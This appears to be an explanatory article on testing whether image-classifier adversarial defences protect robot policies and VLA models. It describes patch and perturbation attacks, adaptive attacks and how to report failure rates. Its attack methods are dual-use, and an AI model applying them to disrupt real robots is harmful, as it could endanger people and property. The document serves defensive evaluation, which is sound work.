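# Testing whether adversarial defences for image classifiers protect robot control policies, and how to report the failure rates

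## Robot policies, attacks and defences

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a neural network's input that makes the network produce a wrong output. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, and the best-known defences date from that work. Many robots now run on similar networks. A *policy* is the learned function that turns a robot's observations, usually camera images and sometimes a written instruction, into actions. An attacker who can alter the images can attack the policy too.

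A classifier handles each image separately, but a policy runs in a *closed loop*, in which each action moves the robot or an object and so changes the next image the policy receives. The robot's owner cares whether a *rollout*, one complete attempt at a task from a given starting state, succeeds or fails. We can therefore judge whether a classifier defence protects a robot by how many rollouts fail.

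### How an attack on a classifier works

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily if the change was chosen for that purpose. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such changes as small but intentionally worst-case.

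Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attack its usual mathematical form. A classifier with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as its output for image $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

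$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The limit that defines $S$ is the *perturbation budget*. The most common budget caps the change to each of a pixel's colour values at $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. With a budget of 8/255, each value can change by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 per cent of the range.

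The quickest way to look for a bad $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves all of them by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

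The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection. After each step, the attacker brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the budget. Both methods need the network's gradients, so they assume an attacker with full access to the model. This assumption is part of the *threat model*, the description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

A classifier's *clean accuracy* is the percentage of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its *robust accuracy* is the percentage that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size, so evaluators run attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, this gives only an upper bound, because a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. A *certificate*,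 which is a proof that the output stays the same under every attack within the budget, gives a lower bound, though often one far below the true value.

RobustBench is also a public leaderboard. To make entries comparable, it fixes the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the paper had a clean accuracy of 92.23 per cent and a robust accuracy of 66.58 per cent. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary training easily passes 96 per cent clean accuracy on the same dataset, so the robust model gave up some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) still takes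 its robust models, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their clean and robust accuracies from this leaderboard.

### What a policy takes in and puts out

At each step, a typical policy for a single robot arm receives one or more camera images, perhaps the robot's joint angles, and perhaps an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". It returns seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one that opens or closes it.

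A robot's action can be slightly wrong, unlike a class label. Many policies divide the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and choose one, which turns control into a series of classifications. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts the choice to the next bin causes a misclassification but barely changes the arm's movement. They therefore designed one of their attacks to push the action as far as possible from the correct one.

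Most of the policies in the attack literature learn by *behaviour cloning*. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and commands, and a network then learns to predict the command from the image. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, taught a two-armed robot to slot in a battery this way from about ten minutes of demonstrations. The training loss measures how far the network's command is from the human's on recorded images, not whether the task succeeded. Even without an attacker, small errors can accumulate until the robot reaches situations that the demonstrations never covered.

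A *diffusion policy* generates a sequence of actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise over several rounds. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Diffusion Policy*. In each round, the network takes the camera image and the current noisy actions, and predicts the noise to subtract. People solve the same situation in different ways, and different random starts can likewise lead to different valid plans. For example, a robot pushing a T-shaped block from below can go round it to the left or to the right, but an average of the two routes would run straight into the block. Because the image affects every round, an attacker can perturb it to change the robot's actions. Differentiating through the whole chain of rounds takes a lot of computation, so Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, optimise their perturbations to disrupt the noise prediction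 in single rounds.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large network that already relates pictures to text and is trained further to output robot actions. The model in *OpenVLA* (2024) has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 recorded robot episodes. An image encoder converts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into vectors, a small projector maps these into the input space of a language model, and the language model outputs the action as tokens, the units in which it normally produces text. *OpenVLA* reassigns the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to the 256 action bins. The model runs at about six actions a second on one high-end consumer graphics card. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most of the vision-language models underlying newer VLAs have 2 to 4 billion parameters, and it lists diffusion and related methods alongside tokens as ways to produce the action.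 The categories therefore overlap, since a VLA can learn by behaviour cloning and generate its actions by diffusion.

Many policies predict an *action chunk*, several future actions at once, from a single observation. Zhao and colleagues used chunks to limit the build-up of errors, since a policy that predicts $k$ actions at a time makes $k$ times fewer decisions. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, used chunks of 8 in simulation and 25 on a real two-armed robot that executes 25 actions a second, and executed each full chunk before querying the policy again. The real robot therefore moved for a full second based on one set of images. An attacker can corrupt a whole chunk by altering one image, but altering images that arrive in the middle of a chunk has no effect because they never reach the policy. Some systems query the policy at every step and average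 the overlapping predictions, so every image has some influence on the motion.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated household manipulation tasks built to study how robots acquire one skill after another. Later researchers adopted four suites of ten tasks each as a general test of policies. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must use location to pick out the right one of two identical bowls. LIBERO-Object changes the object the robot must pick up, and LIBERO-Goal changes the task but keeps the scene fixed. LIBERO-Long, which some papers call LIBERO-10, contains longer tasks.

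Each task's goal is a list of conditions, for example that a drawer is open or that one object is inside another. A rollout succeeds only if all the conditions hold at once. There is no partial credit, so a robot that opens the drawer but drops the bowl beside it is scored the same as one that never moves.

Researchers commonly run 50 rollouts per task, or 500 per suite. Using this protocol, Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 76.5 per cent for the original fine-tuned OpenVLA and 97.1 per cent for their improved version, which also receives a wrist-camera image and the robot's joint state. The corresponding failure rates are 23.5 and 2.9 per cent. The gap is much wider on LIBERO-Long, where the original model fails 46.3 per cent of the time and the improved one 5.5 per cent. The original model therefore fails nearly half its rollouts on that suite before any attack.

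### Whole-image perturbations and patches

A whole-image perturbation changes every pixel slightly. To apply one to a robot exactly as computed, an attacker must alter the images between the camera and the policy, for instance by compromising the software that carries them.

An *adversarial patch* can change a small region of the image by any amount, so the attacker's budget is the area of that region. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made patches that an attacker can print and place in a scene without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a certified defence against patches for image classifiers, describes how the attacker attaches the printed patch to an object. An attacker can place a patch on a robot's table without access to its computer, but the patch has to keep working as the robot's view of it changes. Attackers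 prepare for this by shifting, rotating and distorting the patch at random while they optimise it. Wang and colleagues placed patches in the camera's view of OpenVLA models and report increases in task failure of up to 100 per cent in simulation and 43 per cent on a physical arm.

Failure rates also depend on when the attacker computes the perturbation. Chen, Xue and Chen compared perturbations recomputed for each new image with a single perturbation prepared in advance and added to every image, running 50 rollouts per condition. On a simulated task named Can, a diffusion policy failed 8 per cent of rollouts on clean images and 12 per cent with random noise. The single prepared perturbation raised failures to 90 per cent, and recomputing it raised them to 98. On an easier task, Lift, the same untargeted attacks caused failure in only 20 and 38 per cent of rollouts, from a baseline of zero.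 The small effect of random noise suggests that the attacks worked because the perturbations were optimised, and not simply because they degraded the image.

### Three families of defence

*Adversarial training* changes the model. At each training step, the developer runs an attack on the current network and trains it on the altered images with the correct labels or actions. Developers usually choose a fast attack because it runs at every step.

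*Input purification* leaves the policy as it is and tries to remove the adversarial change from each image before the policy receives it. The processing can be as simple as blurring or compression, or it can use a second network to reconstruct a clean image. Against patches, a purifier may try to find and cover the suspicious region.

*Randomised smoothing* runs the model on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise, and combines the outputs. A small change to the input can shift the combined output only by a limited amount, which yields a certificate under the right conditions.

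Classifier research has measured some of these defence families better than others. RobustBench excludes models with random components, models that run an optimisation at test time, and models whose gradients vanish, because these features can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. This rules out randomised smoothing and some forms of purification, and *VanillaBench* treats the leaderboard as a source of adversarially trained models. Purifiers and smoothed models used in robotics therefore tend to lack a robust accuracy figure comparable with those for adversarially trained models.

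### The four numbers a test needs

Lechner and colleagues note that experiments on research image datasets often report static test metrics, whereas a learned controller runs in a closed loop. For a robot, two failure rates replace clean and robust accuracy. The *benign failure rate* is the share of rollouts that fail when nobody attacks. The *attacked failure rate* is the share that fail under a stated attack, whatever the cause. A test of a defence needs both rates, measured with and without the defence on the same tasks and starting states.

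| | Benign failure rate | Attacked failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the defence** | How often the policy fails anyway | Whether the attack works at all |
| **With the defence** | What the defence costs in normal use | How many failures remain under attack |

Leaving out the benign failure rate can mislead readers badly. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the success of a task-disrupting attack as one minus the task success rate, which is simply the failure rate under attack. It reports 42.8 per cent for one of Wang and colleagues' patch attacks on the VLA π0-FAST, on the ten long LIBERO tasks. Kim and colleagues list a failure rate of 39.8 per cent for a fine-tuned π0-FAST on the same tasks with no attack. The two figures come from different experiments, so their difference does not measure the patch's effect, but it is quite possible that the patch caused only a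 small part of the failures.

The attacked rate with the defence is the hardest of the four to trust. It can look good because the defence works, or because the evaluator reused an attack optimised against the undefended policy and never tried an *adaptive attack*, which is optimised against the defended policy with knowledge of the defence.

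## Why a defence that works on images can fail on a robot

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. It predicts a robot's failure rate only if a mistake on one image has no effect on later images, if the recorded images resemble those the defended robot will see, and if a wrong action does the same harm wherever it occurs. These assumptions are often false for a robot, though sometimes the robot fails less often as a result. Robust accuracy also does not measure how long the defence takes to run.

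### Errors along a rollout

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors in behaviour cloning can compound. Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ on images from an expert's demonstrations, and a task has $T$ steps, each costing at most 1. One mistake can take the robot somewhere the demonstrations never went, where the policy may go on making mistakes at every remaining step. The mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ more, which gives

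$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some tasks the cost really does grow this fast. They also prove a milder bound, $J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ now measured in the states that the policy itself visits. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is.

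A rollout scored once, as success or failure, can cost at most 1 in total. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the standard bound in terms of the range of the total reward, and for a single pass-or-fail score it shrinks from $T^2\varepsilon$ to roughly $T\varepsilon$. That is still little comfort over a long task. Take a policy that makes 200 decisions per rollout, with a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error at each. If the errors are independent, the share of failed rollouts is

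$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

A classifier with 99 per cent robust accuracy would be far ahead of every CIFAR-10 entry in the RobustBench paper. But a robot that made an unrecoverable error in 1 per cent of its decisions would fail 87 per cent of the time on a task of 200 decisions, assuming the errors were independent. To keep failures to 5 per cent, it could make such an error in only about one decision in 3,900.

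The calculation counts each decision once, however many motor commands it produces. If the policy commits to eight actions at a time, the same 200 steps contain 25 decisions, and a 1 per cent error rate per decision causes 22 per cent of rollouts to fail. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. With one decision per step, a 1 per cent rate means an average of two errors per rollout, but if errors come in runs of 20, at most 10 per cent of rollouts contain any.

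A robot policy's failure rate can depend only loosely on its error on each image, as experiments on action chunking show. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on LIBERO. On the ten long tasks, policies that chose one action from each new image failed in 80.2 per cent of rollouts, while those that executed a chunk of several actions from one image failed in 11.3 per cent. On several tasks in a larger LIBERO suite, chunking greatly reduced failures even though both policies predicted the recorded actions about equally well. Part of the explanation is that chunking policies act on older images, taken when the robot had accumulated less error.

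In the opposite case, the robot corrects its errors. Suppose a single bad movement leaves the gripper slightly off, but the policy can correct its position using the next image, so a rollout fails only after five wrong decisions in a row. A policy that errs on 10 per cent of images would then fail in only about 0.2 per cent of 200-decision rollouts, again assuming independent errors. Its 90 per cent accuracy per image would badly understate its success at the task.

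A lasting attack makes that assumption less safe, because the same patch is in view during every attempted correction. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier patch attack on OpenVLA pushed the arm off course only briefly, and the robot typically recovered. The patch introduced in the paper also disrupted the recovery attempts and turned them into detours.

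They scored delay as well as failure. On LIBERO-Spatial, the version of their patch prepared from only ten frames caused 33.4 per cent of rollouts to fail. The combined score was 67.6 per cent. It counts a failure as 1 and a delay as the fraction it used up of the spare steps between the normal finishing time and the 220-step limit. The successful rollouts must therefore have used about half their spare steps on average, and many of them would have failed under a tighter limit.

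An evaluator can measure recovery directly by attacking the image at one step, or replacing one action with a wrong one, and then letting the policy continue on clean images. Repeating this at different steps and with longer disturbances shows at which steps the robot can recover and how long an attack it can tolerate.

### Recorded images and visited states

Most defences alter the policy's behaviour even when nobody attacks. Blurring an image to hide fine detail may make the gripper stop a few millimetres short of a handle. The next image shows a scene slightly different from those in the demonstrations, and the policy may respond to it badly. A test on recorded images cannot detect this, because a human operator chose the actions that led to each image.

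Even without a defence, a policy's error on recorded data is a poor guide to its success at a task. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites a study on robomimic, a manipulation benchmark, in which the saved version of a network that had the lowest error on held-out demonstrations could perform 50 to 100 per cent worse than the best-performing version. It also cites an experiment in which a diffusion policy's held-out loss rose while its success in simulation improved. Lazzati and colleagues use held-out error to study how policies fit the data, but say they do not use it as a proxy for task success.

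Average accuracy can hide errors on the few images that decide whether a task succeeds. In one LIBERO task, the robot must open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, and the human demonstrators pause at the handle for several steps before pulling. Lazzati and colleagues compared a policy that uses the current image with one that uses an older image. Along a recorded demonstration, their errors were similar except around step 80, where the pause occurs. The current image doesn't show how long the arm has waited, so the policy that uses it predicts a mixture of waiting and moving, and in rollouts it goes wrong at this point. A defence that obscured the contact between gripper and handle could cause the same problem while barely changing average accuracy.

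Recorded images can still help an evaluator discard bad candidates before closed-loop testing. Codevilla and colleagues found that choosing better validation data and a better error measure greatly improved the correlation between error on recorded images and driving quality. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* cites work in which counting errors only in the critical parts of a demonstration improved the correlation with success. But the final test has to be in closed loop. In simulated driving by Lechner and colleagues, steering networks trained against larger perturbations could not keep the car safely on the road, while most of the normally trained networks completed every run in familiar conditions.

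To see whether a defence has moved the robot away from familiar states, an evaluator can run the defended policy with no attack and save the images it receives. A human expert then labels each image with the correct action. Ross and colleagues use this procedure to collect training data in their DAgger algorithm. If the policy's error is much higher on these images than on the original demonstrations, the defence is probably taking the robot into unfamiliar states. Repeating the procedure with the undefended policy shows how much of the gap exists without the defence.

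### How far an action can be off

A classifier's label stays the same until another class gets a higher score. A continuous action has no such margin, since almost any change to the image changes the action slightly. Policies that output tokens do have labels, but many small switches to a neighbouring bin can add up if they all go in the same direction.

The error count in the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is also uninformative for continuous actions, because a policy almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly, so nearly every decision would count as wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the error instead. They proved that on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy has a larger error in execution than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the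 task. This can happen even if the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away without intervention. In their simulation of such a task, sending no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

These are worst cases that the researchers constructed for a proof. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain behaviour cloning, and chunking reduced the error further. Foster and colleagues trained imitators for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game at various task lengths, and the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with length. A small leftover error can grow or fade depending on the robot and the task, so action error alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

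Whether a defence prevents failure depends partly on how much position error the task tolerates. Suppose that, despite the defence, an attack adds a bias of $b$ millimetres to every action, and that the policy corrects a fraction $c$ of the observed offset at each step. The offset settles at $b/c$. With a bias of 1 mm and a correction of one half, the gripper ends up 2 mm to one side, which is harmless when reaching for a bowl with 2 cm to spare but too far off to push a peg into a hole with half a millimetre of clearance. If the robot executes eight actions between observations, the bias alone can move the gripper 8 mm off course.

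In their 2024 study of OpenVLA, Wang and colleagues describe a patch that controlled one of the gripper's orientation values. The robot still completed a task with a bowl, because the task needed no change of orientation. Larger errors also did not always cause more failures. Patches that pushed the first of the seven action values towards 0.5 or −0.5 raised the average failure rate in simulation from 23.5 per cent to 82.5 and 87.8 per cent respectively. Patches that aimed for 1.0 or −1.0 raised it less, to 78.4 and 74.2 per cent.

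The most useful measurement here is a tolerance curve. With no image attack, the evaluator adds a constant offset to one action value, records the failure rate, and repeats the test with larger offsets. Separate curves for reaching and insertion show how much error each phase can tolerate. The evaluator can then compare these limits with the errors that an attack still causes in the defended policy's actions. The direction of those errors matters because random errors partly cancel, unlike a steady bias.

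### An attacker with many chances

The standard attack on a classifier looks for the change that does most damage to one image. An attacker who can alter every image a robot receives has a different problem:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T \in S} \Pr(\text{rollout fails}), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t + \delta_t)$$

Each action $a_t$ affects the next image $x_{t+1}$, so the attacker can use one perturbation to prepare for another. A series of small errors that push the robot in one direction may do more harm than large errors that cancel out, so causing the largest possible error on every image is not always the attacker's best plan.

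A printed patch gives the attacker less freedom because its pattern cannot change during the rollout, but it can still cause most rollouts to fail. Wang, Han and colleagues optimised a patch on the first frames of a rollout and left it unchanged afterwards. Across four LIBERO suites, the average failure rate was 81.0 per cent when they used 30 frames and 58.7 per cent when they used ten. On a physical arm, an 18-centimetre printed patch raised the failure rate from 28 to 88 per cent on one task and from 42 to 92 per cent on another, with 50 trials per condition.

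Repeated attempts also make a defence's occasional misses matter more. A filter that cleans 99 per cent of attacked images lets through two in every 200 on average. If the policy outputs actions in chunks, each miss affects a whole chunk.

An attacker who can choose the moment needs to alter even fewer images. Suppose that five of a rollout's 200 steps decide whether the gripper closes around the object. An attacker who alters only those five images leaves 97.5 per cent of the images unchanged, and the average action error over the whole rollout may be very low even if the grasp fails. Wang, Han and colleagues kept their patch in view throughout, so their results do not measure how much an attacker gains by choosing the moment.

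An evaluator can find vulnerable moments by switching the attack on for a short, fixed period and varying when it starts. The period should be longer than an action chunk, so that it includes at least one query to the policy. If most failures come from one or two starting times, an average over random times will understate what an attacker who waits for the right moment could do.

### Other cameras, joint sensors and memory

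If a policy uses several cameras, a patch on the table may appear in only one view. The other views and the joint angles could help the robot correct itself, but only if the network has learned to use them. A purifier can also shift an object's edge in one view but not in another, creating a mismatch that was absent from the policy's training data.

A second sensor may also limit what an image attack can achieve. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a mobile robot that uses its camera only to recognise the gestures that switch it on and off. A separate network steers the robot using laser scans. An attack on the camera could start or stop this robot but could not steer it, so the gesture classifier's robust accuracy is a poor measure of how well the robot avoids obstacles.

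A policy whose memory holds several past images can compare an attacked view with earlier clean ones, but it also keeps attacked images in its input after the attack ends. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies that use a full history typically perform very poorly, probably because they need far more demonstrations to learn from so many possible inputs. Chunking is a simpler form of memory, since the robot continues to act on an old image. In either case, an evaluator who checks only the action taken at the moment of the attack may miss its effect.

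Attacking each camera separately, and then all of them together, shows where the policy is vulnerable. Replacing one clean input with a blank or frozen one shows how much the policy relies on that input. To measure how long an attack's effect stays in the policy's memory, the evaluator can stop the attack partway through a rollout, save each new observation, and give it to a fresh copy of the policy that has no memory of the attack. The effect lasts for the number of steps it takes for the two policies' outputs to match again.

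### Time to compute the defence

Taking an extra tenth of a second per picture doesn't change a classifier's accuracy, but a robot may be moving during that time. For example, an arm that needs ten new actions a second has 100 ms for each. If the policy takes 60 ms and a purifier adds 70 ms, every action arrives 30 ms late. A gripper that keeps moving at 20 cm a second would travel 2.6 cm between the photograph and the resulting action, compared with 1.2 cm without the purifier. The robot could stop and wait instead, but then each step would take 30 per cent longer.

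Randomised smoothing can take much longer because it runs the policy many times for each action. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, a 220-step rollout takes about 37 seconds. Running the policy on ten noisy copies of each image, one after another, would increase that to about six minutes. Processing the copies in parallel reduces the delay but requires more memory and computing power.

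Action chunks can keep some of the extra computing time from delaying the robot. If a robot queries its policy once a second, it can compute the next chunk while it finishes the current one. The new chunk is then based on a slightly older image, which is a disadvantage on some tasks but not others. On the 90-task LIBERO suite, Lazzati and colleagues found that policies working from a deliberately delayed image failed 6.0 per cent of rollouts, compared with 10.8 per cent for policies that executed chunks. On Tool Hang, a robomimic task, the delayed policies failed 48.4 per cent and the chunking policies 24.8 per cent.

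Those delayed policies had learned to predict the right action for a later moment. A slow defence added to an existing policy instead makes each action arrive later than the moment it was meant for. Developers might avoid some of the damage by training the policy with the expected delay.

Simulated tests usually miss the effect of a defence's latency, because the simulator pauses until the policy returns an action. To isolate this effect, an evaluator can run the undefended policy on a real robot, or in a simulator that does not pause, and add a wait as long as the defence would take. Any increase in the benign failure rate then comes from the delay. The wait should vary as the defence's running time does, because one late action at the moment of contact can ruin a rollout even if the average delay is acceptable.

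### What carries over from classifiers

The classifier guarantee that no change within the budget can alter the output would transfer exactly to a robot policy. If the policy and environment are deterministic, the first action under attack would match the benign one, so the next underlying scene would match too, and so on to the end of the episode. The attacked and benign failure rates would then be equal. This is possible in principle for tokenised actions, which can stay exactly the same. For continuous actions, a defence can usually guarantee only that the action changes little, so the outcome again depends on how much error the task tolerates.

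Knowledge about image encoders should also apply to robot policies, because a VLA usually inherits its encoder from a pretrained model, and many other vision systems use similar encoders. If an attack works by distorting the encoder's output, a more stable encoder should help a policy for the same reason it helps a classifier. An evaluator can check whether an attack works this way by comparing the encoder's output on clean and attacked versions of the same frame. If the output barely changes but the action changes a lot, the weakness is in the later parts of the policy, and a more stable encoder may not be enough.

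Driving experiments by Lechner and colleagues give some support for borrowing ideas from classifier research. That research suggests that larger networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and relate the tiles to each other, cope better with adversarial training. Both also drove better than a small standard network after training against large perturbations, though still not safely. Smooth versions of the activation function, which determines each unit's output, had also made classifiers more robust, but they worsened performance in the closed-loop driving tests.

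## How to choose and strengthen the attack

A defended policy's failure rate depends on the attack as much as on the defence. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on LaWAM, an undefended policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. With patches of the same size in the same places, LaWAM failed 11.5 per cent of 400 LIBERO rollouts under one earlier attack method and 63.25 per cent under a new one. An evaluator who had only the earlier method might have concluded that LaWAM hardly needed a defence.

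Tests of defences have the same problem, because a purifier may spoil one particular perturbation while leaving many others that would work.

### Stating the threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. A testable claim for a robot might be that no fixed change of up to 8/255 to the front camera's images raises the failure rate on LIBERO-Spatial above 10 per cent. Defeating the policy with a patch would reveal something useful about it but would not refute that claim.

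The attacker's capabilities need more detail for a robot than for a classifier. The evaluator should state which cameras the attacker can alter, whether the change can vary from step to step, when it starts, and whether the attacker can also alter the joint readings or the instruction. The evaluator should also state whether the attack comes before or after the policy shrinks the image, because under the same cap of 8/255, an attacker can adjust about seven times as many values in a 224-by-224 image as in an 84-by-84 one. A patch that lies still on a table fills more of a wrist camera's view as the gripper approaches, so its area in the first frame can understate the attack budget.

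Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender can still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the observed outputs with the expected ones.

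A *white-box* attack has full access to the model and defence. A *black-box* attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, and often optimises a perturbation against a stand-in model, hoping it will also fool the target. A defence that withstands every white-box attack within a given perturbation budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box one.

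### Five behaviour-cloning methods under one attack

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters for undefended policies. They attacked Diffusion Policy and four other kinds of behaviour cloning:

- Vanilla BC predicts an action directly from the current observation.
- LSTM-GMM has a memory and outputs a mixture of likely actions.
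- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and picks the best.
- VQ-BET picks from a learned vocabulary of action chunks and then refines its choice.

The three simulated tasks, from easiest to hardest, are Lift, where the robot raises a cube; Can, where it moves a drink can between bins; and Square, where it fits a square nut over a rod.

The attack was a *universal perturbation*, a single change $\delta$ that the attacker computes beforehand and adds to every image:

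$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\left[L(\pi(x+\delta), a)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded demonstrations, $x$ an image, $a$ the human's action and $L$ the method's training loss. The budget $\varepsilon$ was 16/256 on both cameras, and the attack did not change the joint readings. Each result comes from 150 rollouts, 50 for each of three random seeds.

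The attack reduced Diffusion Policy's success rate from 1.00 to 0.47 on Lift and from 0.96 to 0.01 on Square. The table gives all the results as failure rates in per cent, first without the attack and then with it.

| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 3 → 93 | 24 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| LSTM-GMM | 5 → 100 | 10 → 95 | 49 → 100 |
| IBC | 24 → 31 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 99 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 → 53 | 3 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
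| VQ-BET | 0 → 59 | 3 → 99 | 41 → 98 |

Every policy that could do Can or Square without an attack almost always failed under attack. IBC could do neither task even without an attack, so its results there can't be used to judge the attack. The methods are easier to tell apart on Lift, but the averages leave out a lot of variation. Diffusion Policy's success under attack had a standard deviation of 0.34 across seeds, so it may have succeeded often with one seed and rarely with another.

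Kalra and colleagues also tried perturbations optimised against a separately trained policy of the same kind, which they call a grey-box attack. On Lift, Diffusion Policy failed 3 per cent of rollouts under this attack, compared with 53 per cent under the white-box attack, so a defence tested only with the grey-box attack would have had almost no failures to prevent. On Can, the policy failed 100 per cent of rollouts under both attacks.

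The researchers found that attacks generally transferred best between policies trained with the same method, but there were clear exceptions. LSTM-GMM failed 52 per cent of Can rollouts under perturbations made for another LSTM-GMM policy and 89 per cent under perturbations made for Diffusion Policy. An evaluator who can't use the target's own weights should therefore try several stand-in models, including some that use a different method from the target.

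### Controls for noise and occlusion

A policy may fail under attack simply because its images are noisy or partly covered. To check for this, Kalra and colleagues added random values to the images, drawn uniformly from the range the budget allowed. On Lift, this noise reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to 0.41, compared with 0.95 in a separate set of unattacked rollouts. The other four policies did no worse with the noise.

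LSTM-GMM failed 66 per cent of Lift rollouts under a perturbation made for Vanilla BC, 61 percentage points above its unattacked rate. Random noise alone caused it to fail 59 per cent, so optimising the perturbation may have contributed only seven points. Without the random-noise control, the whole rise could be mistaken for an effect of optimisation. A defence that removed ordinary noise could greatly reduce these failures without stopping a stronger attack.

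Uniform random noise is also a rather weak control because its values average only half the budget in magnitude, while attacks that move pixels in signed steps tend to push many pixels to the edge of the budget. Shuffling the pixels of the optimised perturbation gives a closer match because it keeps the values but destroys the pattern. If the attack uses one fixed perturbation, the control should also stay fixed throughout the rollout.

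Testing with random noise cannot replace an attack, however many trials the evaluator runs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

The matching control for a patch is an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place. Liu and colleagues used a random pattern. The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The last column shows the results for the more effective of their two patches against LaWAM.

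| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4.5 | 37.75 | 67.5 |
| LaWAM | 1 | 7.75 | 63.25 |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5 | 14 | 61.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.75 | 12.5 | 50 |
| π0 | 7 | 23.75 | 74 |

The researchers optimised the patch against FastWAM, and for that policy the random pattern accounts for more than half of the rise in failures. On LIBERO-Spatial, 45 per cent of rollouts failed with the random pattern, slightly more than the 42 per cent that failed with their other optimised patch. LaWAM was much less sensitive to the random pattern, so most of its failures seem to come from the optimisation.

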